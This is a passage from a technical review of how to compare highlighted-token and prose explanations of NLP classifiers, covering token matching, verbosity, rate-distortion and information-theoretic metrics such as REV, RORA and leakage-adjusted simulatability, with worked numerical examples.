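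This measure still leaves out how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's other outputs. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) points out that a description can have very high mutual information with a model without helping to explain it, and argues that descriptions should also point to predictable regularities. If the film-review classifier reacts strongly to "unfortunately", a student who learns this can predict its output on many other reviews. An explanation can give at most one bit of information about a single binary decision, but it can give more about future decisions.

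Adding words does not reliably add information of this kind. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that brief expert explanations focused on the core decision rule helped people who already did fairly well at the task. Longer, better-structured explanations from language models gave no advantage over learning alone, although a language model had rated them highly. The result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* likewise concludes that simulatability depends more on the information provided than on fluent wording.

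### Matching the number of tokens

Matching by token count has been tested in practice, but only among highlights. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compared highlights made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Each pair links the two parts of an input, either a premise and a hypothesis in SNLI, the inference dataset on which e-SNLI is based, or a claim and its evidence in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The teachers were two pretrained language models, BERT and BART. For each type of highlight, the scores came from three attribution techniques, based on attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens.

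The matching rule starts from the span pairs, which usually contain the most tokens. For input x, let T_span(x, k) be the set of different tokens in the k highest-scoring span pairs. The threshold is the size of this set:

θ = |T_span(x, k)|

The other two types then get enough single tokens or token pairs to reach θ different tokens. Suppose the top span pair links "a race dog" in a premise to "around its yard" in a hypothesis. It contains six tokens, so the single-token highlight gets its six highest-scoring tokens. The token-pair highlight gets three pairs, or more if some tokens occur in several pairs.

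In the simulatability test, the threshold came from the single highest-scoring span pair. The students had the same design as their teachers. In one format, symbols in the text marked the highlighted tokens and gave their rank. In the other, the highlighted words were repeated at the end of the input. Unlike in learning-based evaluation, students also saw highlights at test time. The table shows their gains in F1 score (here, a measure of agreement with the teacher's labels) over students without explanations, averaged over two datasets and three attribution techniques.

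| Student and presentation | Span pairs | Token pairs | Single tokens | Settings where span pairs did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, marked in the text | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5 of 6 |
| BERT, added at the end | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2 of 6 |
| BART, marked in the text | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 of 6 |
| BART, added at the end | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6 of 6 |

Span pairs had the highest average in every row, but the ranking in individual settings depended on the presentation. With BERT, SNLI and integrated gradients, for example, span pairs gained 4.2 points and single tokens 1.3 when symbols marked them in the text. When the same words were placed at the end, span pairs gained 3.5 points and single tokens 3.7. The largest gain in the experiment, 8.3 points, came from single tokens. If presentation can reverse the ranking of two highlights with equal token counts, it could matter even more in a comparison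 with prose.

Matching the number of tokens also does not count the links between them. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein acknowledge that their framework adjusts only for the number of tokens and flattens the span pairs to do so. The students could still see which tokens belonged together from shared rank marks or the punctuation, so a span pair gave them information that the threshold did not account for.

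The three types do not have equal message lengths either. For a premise of 14 tokens and a hypothesis of 8, with every choice equally probable, one span pair takes about 12 bits, six single tokens take 16 and three separate token pairs take 17. Rank marks add almost 10 bits to the single tokens and fewer than 3 to the token pairs. Span pairs helped students most but have the shortest message under this code, so it is hard to attribute their lead to a larger number of bits. The links may have helped, or perhaps neighbouring words are easier to interpret than scattered ones.

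The threshold is hard to apply to prose because counting only the words an explanation shares with the input can leave out much of its content. In the inference annotations Jiang and colleagues collected, the written explanations mentioned far fewer of the highlighted words when annotators had chosen all three labels. These annotators wrote that the sentences were hard to understand, which is informative but mostly uses words that aren't in the input. Counting every word would bring back the problem of treating a written word and a highlighted token as equal. In the thesis that includes the token-matching study, Sun applies the threshold only to highlights and recommends comparing formats in particular applications, such as education and healthcare.

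### Concise and comprehensive explanations

An explainer can usually produce explanations of several lengths, and the length chosen can change its score. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studied this in prose explanations from 75 language models. It used the word-insertion test of faithfulness, which adds a random adjective or adverb and checks whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, a teacher is warning her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Changing "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy" moved the prediction from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation mentioned "exultantly". In another, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the prediction, but the explanation didn't mention the added word.

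The 41 models trained to follow instructions received five versions of the prompt. Four specified explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", and the fifth gave no instruction about length. For each version, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of prediction-changing words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other inserted words that they mention. Both rates tend to rise as explanations get longer.

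An earlier test counted only true positives, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input. Later tests used the correlation between a word's effect on the prediction and its mention in the explanation, but Siegel and colleagues found that these tests favour concise explanations when few insertions have any effect. On ComVE, a dataset in which the model must spot the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the largest models they tested.

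Their formula for the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's concise explanations have a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1, while its comprehensive ones have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5. If half of the insertions change the prediction, both score 0.44. If only 1.4% do, the concise explanations score 0.15 and the comprehensive ones 0.09, because almost all of the inserted words leave the prediction unchanged.

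Siegel and colleagues proposed a metric called F-AUROC. It plots TPR against FPR for all five prompts, adds the corner points that any model could reach trivially, and measures the area under the outer boundary. With only the two prompts in the example above, the area would be 0.78. Repeating the whole input gives 0.5, the lowest possible value. Larger models scored higher within each model family. In the Qwen 2.5 family, instruction-trained models and models with only general pretraining often differed only in their position on the same curve. In those cases, one kind wrote more inclusive explanations but was no better at separating influential words from harmless ones.

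A comparison between formats could confuse verbosity with quality in the same way. The metric could in principle be applied to highlights by counting each marked word as a mention and varying the quota to get the points on the curve. But it would be a narrow test for prose because it covers only single adjectives and adverbs, misses synonyms, and counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation calls it irrelevant. It also measures faithfulness rather than how much a student learns.

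### Comparing curves instead of points

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, offers a more general way to handle length. The rate is the length of the compressed description, and the distortion is the error that remains when the receiver uses it. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, applied the idea to highlights. They keep a set S of input features, replace the rest with random values to get an altered input y, and measure how much the classifier's score Φ changes:

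D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ]

R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

R(ε) is the size of the smallest set of features that keeps the distortion within ε. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. An experimenter keeps the 20 highlighted tokens and fills the other positions in two equally probable ways, for which the classifier then gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75. The distortion is the average of ½(0.05)² and ½(0.20)², or about 0.011. R(ε) is measured in features, but log2 C(200, |S|) would convert it to bits.

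Macdonald and colleagues compared their method with seven others, including LIME, on handwritten digits and colour photographs. They started from a random image, restored the original pixels in the order of importance each method gave them, and measured the distortion as they went. On the photographs, their method reduced distortion fastest at low rates but did not have the lowest distortion at every rate. A different method could therefore have come out best if they had tested only one rate.

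The same could happen with highlights and prose. Suppose highlights give a student a simulatability gain of 1 percentage point at 30 bits per explanation, 2 at 60 and 3 at 90, while sentences give 2, 2.5 and 2.5. Sentences are then half a point ahead at 60 bits and half a point behind at 90. Plotting gain against length shows both results and lets an experimenter check how much the conclusion depends on the code. If prose actually took 4 bits per token instead of the assumed 2, every point on its curve would move to double its length. The case for a format would be much stronger if it stayed ahead after such a change than if it won at a single length.

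The curve can also show how many bits each format needs for the same result. In the example, a 2-point gain takes 60 bits with highlights and 30 with sentences. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on handwritten digits in this way, choosing the shortest description among those with equal error. The shortest one used features that looked like pen strokes. With fewer active features, the autoencoder learned something close to whole digits, and with more it learned small fragments. They also argue that compression alone does not make an explanation interpretable, because a reader must be able to understand its parts separately.

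Pruthi and colleagues already provide such a curve for highlights by testing four quotas. On a 200-token review, quotas of 5% to 40% correspond to about 54 to 190 bits, and accuracy with attention highlights peaked at the 20% quota, or 141 bits. For prose, an experimenter could use length instructions like those of Siegel and colleagues and measure the resulting message lengths. The number of training examples should stay fixed, because each extra example also adds another label from the teacher.

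Such curves describe particular explainers rather than the formats. R(ε) refers to the best possible highlight of each size, and Macdonald and colleagues proved that even approximating that highlight well is computationally intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions. Nobody has a procedure for finding the best possible sentence either, so a poor curve for prose might only mean that the explainer wrote badly.

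### What distortion could mean for prose

Macdonald and colleagues' distortion has no direct equivalent for a sentence, because a sentence contains no input features to hold fixed. One could instead generate new reviews that fit the sentence and measure how far the classifier's scores move. For the example sentence, these would be reviews with some praise for the photography but more complaints about the plot and the lead actor. The result would depend on the generator and on what counts as fitting. A false sentence about tedious music could also do well on this test, as it could on the sufficiency test.

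A definition that suits both formats comes from treating the student's errors as the distortion. Rao defines an explanation as an interpretable function g that approximates the model f, with an expected error of

E_D(f, g) = E_{x∼D}[ d(f(x), g(x)) ]

where D is a distribution of inputs and d measures the distance between two outputs. Let g be the student's predictions after training, and let d be 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. The expected error is then one minus the simulation accuracy. In Rao's theory, the lowest achievable error never rises as the complexity limit on g increases. A real student's error can rise with longer explanations, as it did at Pruthi and colleagues' 40% quota, because the student may use the extra material badly. Rao's limit also applies to the whole function g, whereas message length covers only the explanation and not what the student already knew.

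The drawback is that the distortion now depends on the student. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) notes that model-based measures cannot completely separate how much information an explanation contains from how easily a model can use it. If a student learns little from prose, the prose may contain little information about the teacher, or the student may be bad at learning from prose.

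The comparison also depends on the choice of test inputs. Rao shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to be accurate in a limited region of inputs. For example, the explanation "The tedious plot and the wooden lead performance outweigh it" might predict the classifier's output well on lightly edited versions of the same review but poorly on reviews of documentaries. Both formats should therefore be tested on the same inputs, and a format that does better on close variants of a review may not do better on new reviews.

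## Can we measure how much each format says about the decision?

Message length counts all the bits needed to transmit an explanation, including those unrelated to the teacher. Information theory also has measures of how much one variable reveals about another. These measures don't depend on an explanation's format, so several researchers have used them to evaluate highlights, prose or both.

### Mutual information and usable information

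The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a variable Y. If a classifier labels half of all film reviews positive and half negative, the entropy of its label is 1 bit. The mutual information between the label Y and the explanation E is the amount by which seeing E reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Suppose the explanations mention the plot for 400 of 500 negative reviews and 100 of 500 positive ones. Someone who knows only whether an explanation mentions the plot can guess the label with 80% accuracy. Knowing this reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so it provides 0.28 bits of information.

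Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Putting every explanation into a secret code would leave it unchanged, although no student could read the result. Usable information, or V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this by limiting the predictors to a family V, such as all the models an experimenter could get by training BERT. It is the drop in the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can reach:

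H_V(Y) = min_{f∈V} E[ −log f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y | E) = min_{f∈V} E[ −log f[E](Y) ]

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

Here f[E](Y) is the predictor's probability for the correct label given the explanation, and ∅ is an empty input. (An E before an opening square bracket means an average.) In practice, an experimenter trains one predictor with explanations and one without, then compares their losses on test data.

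A student usually has the input X as well, so the more relevant quantity is what the explanation adds to it. This is the conditional usable information:

I_V(E → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, E)

Suppose the best predictor in the family gives the classifier's label a probability of 0.8 on every review, and the best predictor that also sees explanations gives it 0.9. The losses are 0.32 and 0.15 bits, so the explanations add 0.17 bits of usable information.

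### The problem with a deterministic teacher

Most classifiers are deterministic: the same review always gets the same label. If F is the function that the teacher computes, then Y = F(X), and the input leaves no uncertainty about the label. The exact conditional mutual information is then

I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E) = 0 − 0 = 0

This holds for every explanation in either format, whatever its quality. The 0.17 bits in the example are positive only because no predictor in the family could predict the teacher's label perfectly from the review. A stronger student that already gave the label a probability of 0.99 could gain at most 0.015 bits from any explanation.

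I(Y; E | X) can be positive for a language model that samples its answers, because the input doesn't fully determine the answer. But it would then measure what the explanation reveals about the random draw, which isn't what a reader wants to learn about the model.

The student in learning-based evaluation has both the review and the label during training. What it lacks is knowledge of F. The quantity that matters is therefore

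I(F; E | X, Y) = H(F | X, Y) − H(F | X, Y, E)

where the probabilities describe the student's uncertainty about which function the teacher computes.

Suppose the student considers four functions equally likely. The first three label a review negative if it contains "tedious", "wooden" or "unfortunately" respectively, and the fourth does so if complaints outnumber compliments. All four label our film review negative, so the review and its label leave 2 bits of uncertainty about F. A prose explanation that accurately states the rule removes both bits, while one that only repeats the label removes none. If a one-token highlight would be "tedious" for both the first and fourth functions, highlights provide 1.5 bits on average.

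Learning-based evaluation tests a student's knowledge of F through predictions on other inputs. For example, if a new review contains "tedious" but neither of the other two words, and has more compliments than complaints, only the first function would label it negative. Before seeing any explanation of the original review, the student has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about this label. The prose removes all of it, while the highlight removes 0.31 bits on average. If the new review contained "unfortunately" instead of "tedious", both would remove all 0.81 bits. A test on new inputs can therefore miss a difference in what two explanations reveal about F, depending on which inputs the experimenter chooses.

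Estimating I(F; E | X, Y) directly would require explanations for many teachers that compute different functions. The usual estimators vary the input but use a single source of labels, so F never varies.

Rao instead compares an explanation with the mutual information between a model's inputs and outputs, I(X; f(X)). For a two-label classifier this is at most 1 bit, even if describing the classifier takes millions of bits. Rao also states that an explanation can capture no more of this information than the length of the shortest program that computes the explanation. This cannot be true in general, because a very short program can copy its input, and the copy contains all the input's information.

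*The Query Channel* (2026) comes closer to measuring knowledge of the teacher. It treats the correct explanation as an unknown, Φ, and measures how much the model's outputs on masked copies of the input reveal about it. If Φ is a set of 20 tokens out of 200, the initial uncertainty is about 90 bits. A query that returned only a positive or negative label could remove at most one bit, so finding the exact set would take at least 90 queries. However, Φ explains only one input, not the whole function, and the method depends on masking, so prose plays no part in it.

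### Highlights and prose in one framework

In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) applied two measures, relevance and informativeness, to both formats. Relevance is the mutual information between the explanation and the input, I(X; E), and informativeness is that between the explanation and the label, I(Y; E).

The experiment used 12,000 items from e-SNLI, a natural-language inference dataset, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. The highlighted-token explanations kept the tokens that human annotators had marked and blanked out the rest. ChatGPT wrote the natural-language explanations from a prompt containing the item's two sentences followed by "The label is [correct label] because". Three embedding models, from OpenAI, Cohere and the RoBERTa family, turned each text into a list of 1,024 or 1,536 numbers.

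To estimate relevance, Zhu and Rudzicz trained a model to pick the right explanation for each input out of a batch of N. If L_N is its average loss, the estimate is

Î(X; E) = log N − L_N

This method, InfoNCE, can never give an average above ln N nats, where N is the batch size and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. For the usual batch of 64, the limit is 4.16 nats. Several of Zhu and Rudzicz's example explanations reach it, so the real amount of shared information could be much larger. On the same data, six estimators gave averages from −197 to 1.42 million nats, and Zhu and Rudzicz chose InfoNCE because its results varied least.

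The table shows informativeness, measured as V-information in nats, for two of the embeddings. Each predictor used in the measurement was a single linear layer.

| Explanation | Relevance, OpenAI | Relevance, RoBERTa | Informativeness, OpenAI | Informativeness, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 3.41 | 0.061 | 0.0029 | 0.0105 |
| ChatGPT prose | 2.88 | 0.000 | −0.0018 | 0.0321 |

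Which format is more informative depends on the embedding used to measure it. Highlights are more informative than prose with the OpenAI embedding, but prose is about three times as informative as highlights with RoBERTa, even though the explanations are the same in both cases.

The scores are also too small to be credible measures of what the explanations contain. Three equally common labels have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and the highest informativeness score in the table is only 3% of that. The negative score must be an estimation error, because an optimal predictor could ignore the explanation and do no worse than without it. The RoBERTa relevance scores show the problem most clearly, since they imply that the highlights are almost unrelated to the sentences annotators copied them from.

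Another apparent fault, based on scores for individual items, is a poor baseline. The baseline predictor received random noise in place of an explanation. With the Cohere embedding, the highlight "man woman", for a pair of sentences that differ only in that word, gets an informativeness score of 3.56 nats. Under the standard formula for single items, this is possible only if the baseline gave the correct label a probability below 3%, although a blind guess would give it about a third. The paper's text and table also disagree, which adds to the uncertainty. In the text, prose gets a higher informativeness score with the OpenAI embedding than with RoBERTa, but the table shows the reverse.

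Zhu and Rudzicz also concluded that prose explanations lose some relevance as they become more informative, while highlights do not. With the OpenAI embedding, however, the correlation between the two scores was −0.056 for prose and −0.059 for highlights. The formats differed more with the Cohere embedding, at −0.142 for prose and 0.044 for highlights, but all four correlations are weak.

High relevance may not even be desirable. Zhu and Rudzicz think it goes with fewer invented details. In their data, it mostly tracked similarity in wording and meaning, which explained 57% of its variance for prose with the OpenAI embedding. Highlights have an advantage on such a measure because all their words come from the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the same quantity as a measure of parsimony, for which lower scores are better, so the OpenAI results favour prose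 by that standard.

### What the experiment could not measure

The experiment had no teacher model, so better estimators alone could not have shown which format reveals more about a model. The labels came from the dataset, and both kinds of explanation justified those labels. A student could have learned something from a highlight about how annotators judge inference, but not about how a classifier does.

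ChatGPT had also been given the label when it wrote the prose. An explanation consisting only of "the label is contradiction" would have the highest possible informativeness, because I(Y; E) includes any information about the label, whatever its source. ChatGPT might have chosen a different label by itself, so its sentences do not necessarily explain its own judgement either.

Finally, people made the highlights and ChatGPT wrote the prose, so a difference between the scores could reflect who produced each explanation rather than its format. Having the same people produce both, as the e-SNLI annotators did, would remove this problem but not the other two.

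### REV and the vacuous explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to separate useful information from mere repetition of the label. Their baseline is a vacuous explanation b, which combines the input and the label in a sentence without giving a reason. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score for an explanation e of label y is

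REV(x, y, e) = log g[e, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where g and g′ are two trained language models, one of which sees the explanation as well as the vacuous sentence. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.9, the score is 0.59 nats. An explanation that only restates the answer should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with detailed human explanations. The human explanations scored 0.79, and those from a model given the correct answer scored 0.78. Models that chose the answer themselves scored 0.58 if they gave it before the explanation and 0.56 if they gave it afterwards. Crowdworkers who rated 230 examples ranked the four sources in the same order. Two earlier accuracy-based metrics, including leakage-adjusted simulatability, ranked the last two in the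 opposite order and gave high scores to vacuous explanations.

REV scores were much lower on e-SNLI, at 0.075 for human explanations and below 0.01 for generated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". The baseline may also lower the scores. For natural language inference, the vacuous sentence states whether the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, so g′ can get the label from that sentence and an explanation can add little.

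The deterministic-teacher problem also applies here. A vacuous sentence that includes the label leaves no uncertainty about it, so the exact conditional information is zero, and a positive REV score depends on g′ failing to recover the label. On ECQA, g′ is not given the question or the answer choices separately, so it can fail to identify which part of the sentence is the answer. Some of the score may therefore reflect how much the explanation helps locate the answer, rather than whether it gives a reason for it.

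Chen and colleagues also applied REV to two language models' own answers, scoring the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. The reasoning supported the answers about equally well whether or not they were right. This is not a defect for simulation, because a student trying to copy a model would also want explanations of its mistakes. But g and g′ were trained on correct answers and human explanations, not on the behaviour of GPT-3 or LaMDA. A high score therefore shows that the reasoning fits the answer, even though the model could have reached that answer in another way.

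### RORA's guard against leakage

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that REV could still reward explanations that leak the label. They split an explanation into a leaking part and the rest, and aimed to measure only the usable information that the rest adds to the input:

I_V(E∖E_leak → Y | X)

Deleting the leaking words doesn't work well, because they can still be inferred from the gaps. A gap before the main verb, for example, may show that a negation was removed. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that writes a prose explanation with each verdict. With the explicit label words masked, a classifier could still recover the verdict from the explanation alone in 99.8% of all cases, and in 97.8% of the cases where the detector was wrong.

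RORA instead tries to make the evaluating model ignore the leaks, in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. An attribution method, integrated gradients, identifies the tokens it relies on, and RORA treats these as leaks. The assumption is that such a small model can pick up shortcuts but not reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites the leaking parts once for each possible label. The rest of the explanation stays the same, as does the correct label, so the rewritten words no longer indicate it reliably.
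3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features whose relation to the label changes between them. The score is its log probability for the correct label minus that of a model that sees only the input.

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists facts such as "People can ride horses." Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared human explanations like this one with versions that give away the answer. The third column of the table shows RORA without its three safeguards.

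| Explanation | RORA | Without safeguards | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 |
| Facts followed by the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 |

An evenly split true-or-false label has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is the maximum score. Without safeguards, the answer alone scores almost that much. With safeguards, the facts score about three times as much as the answer alone, and adding the answer to the facts makes almost no difference. REV ranks the answer alone first and the human facts last.

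RORA scores also matched human judgments better than REV scores did. Explanations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 had RORA scores of 0.283, 0.253, 0.100 and 0.061, and crowdworkers ranked the four models in the same order. Across individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. On ECQA, REV scores for the human explanations were well above those for the bare answer and the restated question and answer, and slightly above those for the version with the answer added at the end. But in their ECQA test, Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that restating the question got a REV score of 0.436, while the human explanations got 0.284.

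Neither metric measures an absolute amount of information. When Jiang, Lu and colleagues replaced RORA's evaluating model with a larger one, the score for the human facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. Chen and colleagues got different amounts from four evaluating models, although all four ranked the sources of explanations in the same order. These rankings covered only prose explanations. In Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment, which compared explanations in different formats, changing the embedding reversed the order.

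### Could REV or RORA score a highlight?

Both metrics accept any text, so an experimenter could enter the highlighted words instead of a sentence, but the result would be hard to interpret.

REV gives higher scores to explanations that add information missing from the input and the label. In the race dog example, the sentence "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" adds a fact, while a highlight on "track" and "yard" only repeats words already in the vacuous explanation. The highlight could still help by showing which words matter, but REV would tend to score prose higher because of how it defines new information. That would be reasonable if the aim were to find explanations with useful background knowledge. For learning about the teacher's function, though, a highlight on "unfortunately" can be more valuable than a new fact about film-making.

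RORA has a different problem, because its small model would quickly learn that "tedious" and "wooden" predict a negative label and would mark them as leaks. In sentiment classification, the teacher may have relied on these words, so removing their influence would remove the content of a good highlight. The rewriting step might also replace "tedious" with "gripping", which does not occur in the review. Since the evaluating model has the review, it might be able to use this mismatch to tell original highlights from rewritten ones.

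Even a version that solved these problems would measure the wrong thing for a comparison based on simulation. RORA conditions on the input, so with a deterministic teacher and unlimited predictors its score would be zero for every explanation. It also gives the evaluating model an explanation of the same item whose label the model must predict, so the score does not measure whether the explanation would help with the next review.

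### Information measures since 2025

More recent studies have fixed some of these faults separately. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* uses a label for whether the model relied on the supplied text or on memory, so its scores do concern the model's own behaviour. Its findings were consistent whether it used the top three, five or nine importance scores. Sun (2026) uses the same estimator, again only for highlights. The estimator takes a short list of numbers, so a sentence would first have to be converted to an embedding, the step at which Zhu and Rudzicz's comparison became unstable.

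*MCIR* (2026) computes attributions using conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one feature gives about the model's output beyond what a chosen group of related features already gives. It conditions on only part of the input, so the result can be nonzero even for a deterministic model. The same approach could measure how much information a highlighted word adds to that of its neighbours, but a sentence about the input isn't one of the input's features.

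Estimates for prose still depend on more than explanation quality. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in prose explanations and their average length across seven datasets. The information estimates ranged from −0.222 for sentiment classification to 0.178 for school mathematics problems. With only seven datasets, the correlation may reflect differences between tasks, since mathematics problems need longer explanations and are also hard to answer without them. Even so, it is a reason to report length next to any information score.

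*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) considers explanations of different types together. It defines the richness of an explanation as the amount of intelligible information it conveys about the model's behaviour, which is similar to information about F. The gain from a second explanation is its own richness minus what it shares with the first. By this definition, a sentence adds more to a highlight if it states a relation than if it only lists the same words. These definitions are conceptual, and applying them would still require a way to measure richness.

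Another option is to measure how useful the information is instead of counting bits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it can improve performance on a specified decision task. They distinguish the best performance that any agent could reach with the explanation, the part of that value that people do not already achieve without it, and the actual effect of showing it to them. The first two quantities would show how much a format could help, and the third how much of that help people get. A highlight and a sentence could then be compared on the same scale, even without agreement on how many bits each contains. For simulation, the task would have to involve new inputs and an agent that does not already know the teacher's function, because otherwise every explanation would again have no value.

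## How can a test stop an explanation from simply giving away the answer?

When a student has to predict a model's output and sees the explanation for that same input, the explanation can give away the output without showing how the model reached it. REV and RORA adjust for this leakage in natural-language explanations. A comparison with highlighted-token explanations has to account for leakage in both formats, and the two leak in different ways.

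A natural-language explanation can state the output, as in "The review is negative because the plot is tedious." Even when it doesn't, readers can often infer the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, meaning a trained model could predict the answer from the explanation alone.

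A highlight can give away the answer through the words it contains. Anyone who sees only "tedious", "wooden" and "unfortunately" will guess that a film review is negative. Attribution methods that select features supporting the predicted class can make this worse. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such a method can make the predicted class look more probable than it is by omitting features that count against that class. In the film review, it might leave out the praise for the photography.

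A highlight can also leak the answer through a hidden convention. Pruthi and colleagues designed one by hand, making the position of their trivial highlights depend on the label, but networks can also learn one. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a 2021 proof by Jethani and colleagues about two networks trained together: a selector that chooses input features and a predictor that sees only those features. If there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can signal each class by marking a different position. The selector can also omit important features. Suppose a classifier uses the word "scary" to identify horror films and "funny" to identify comedies. A highlight on "scary" already suggests a horror film, so a selector penalized for each marked token may leave out "horror", even though the decision also depended on it.

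*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines leakage by separating the information in a word from the information in its selection. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it selected a word changes the label's probability, compared with knowing only that the word is in the input. Suppose half of all reviews containing "hours" are negative, but 90% are negative among those where the selector marks only "hours". The difference comes from the selection. An accurate highlight can also fail this test, because "hours" may push the classifier towards a negative label only in the reviews where the method marks it. The definition has no obvious equivalent for prose explanations, since it requires words that are in the input whether or not they are selected.

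### Separating leaking from non-leaking explanations

Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) uses a student, a T5 language model, to predict the model's output separately from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the student predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. During training, they randomly removed either the input or the explanation so that the student would learn to use both.

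They then calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking explanations (k = 1) and non-leaking ones (k = 0), and take the plain average:

LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ_{i: k_i = k} ( 1[ŷ_i | x_i, e_i] − 1[ŷ_i | x_i] )

LAS = ½ (LAS_0 + LAS_1)

Here n_k is the number of examples in group k, and each bracket equals 1 if the student predicts the output ŷ_i correctly from what follows the bar. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and they raise the student's accuracy on the reviews they explain from 80% to 98%. The other 100 raise accuracy on their reviews from 70% to 74%. The overall gain is 16.6 percentage points, but LAS is the average of 18 and 4, or 11 points. Weighting the groups equally keeps the larger one, usually the leaking group, from dominating the score.

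The adjustment can change the ranking considerably. Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems built on T5, on commonsense questions and SNLI.

| Source of explanations | Accuracy with explanations, commonsense questions | LAS, commonsense questions | LAS, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| One explanation per possible answer, then a choice | 88.5% | 10.3 | 6.7 |
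| Explanation first, then an answer from a second model | 82.2% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| One model that explains the answer it has chosen | 92.3% | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| One model that explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | −15.8 |

On the commonsense questions, the model that explained its chosen answer produced the highest accuracy, but its LAS score was indistinguishable from zero. Its explanations apparently made the answer easy to guess without adding much else.

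Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem. LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one group is empty, and it can be high for the wrong reason if all but one leak. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations only restate the label, raising the student's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the remaining one changes nothing. LAS is then 10 points, although the student has learned nothing from the explanations about how the classifier works. If the remaining explanation happened to correct one wrong prediction, LAS would be 60 points.

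Hase and colleagues' data come close to this limit. On SNLI, one model explained the answer it had chosen, and the student matched that answer 99.97% of the time. Few of the model's explanations did not leak, and its LAS score on the development set was 2.7 with a margin of error of 8.6. The objection is less damaging when both groups are large, and dividing explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage instead of two typically changed the scores by less than a point. Even then, the leaking group contributes its full gain to the average, including any part that comes from restating the output.

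The first three authors checked the measure by playing the student on 600 examples. Their leakage judgements correlated with T5's results at 0.53, and their LAS scores for individual examples correlated with T5's at 0.29. T5 missed 87 of the 428 explanations that they found to leak. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality were unrelated to LAS and most closely associated with leakage. Asking people which format is better could therefore favour the one that states the answer more openly.

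The formula does not require prose, so an experimenter could give the student highlighted words instead of sentences, but the grouping would cause problems. In sentiment classification, most good highlights would count as leaking because they contain opinion words. Some useless highlights would too. With two equally common labels, a student that guesses from a blank explanation is right half the time, so half of all blank explanations would count as leaking. If sentences leaked for 950 of 1,000 reviews and highlights for 700, each format's non-leaking score would also come from a different set of reviews, possibly of different difficulty. Grouping the reviews by whether either explanation leaks would at least keep the sets the same.

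Wiegreffe and colleagues use a simpler rationale-quality score, which makes no adjustment for leakage:

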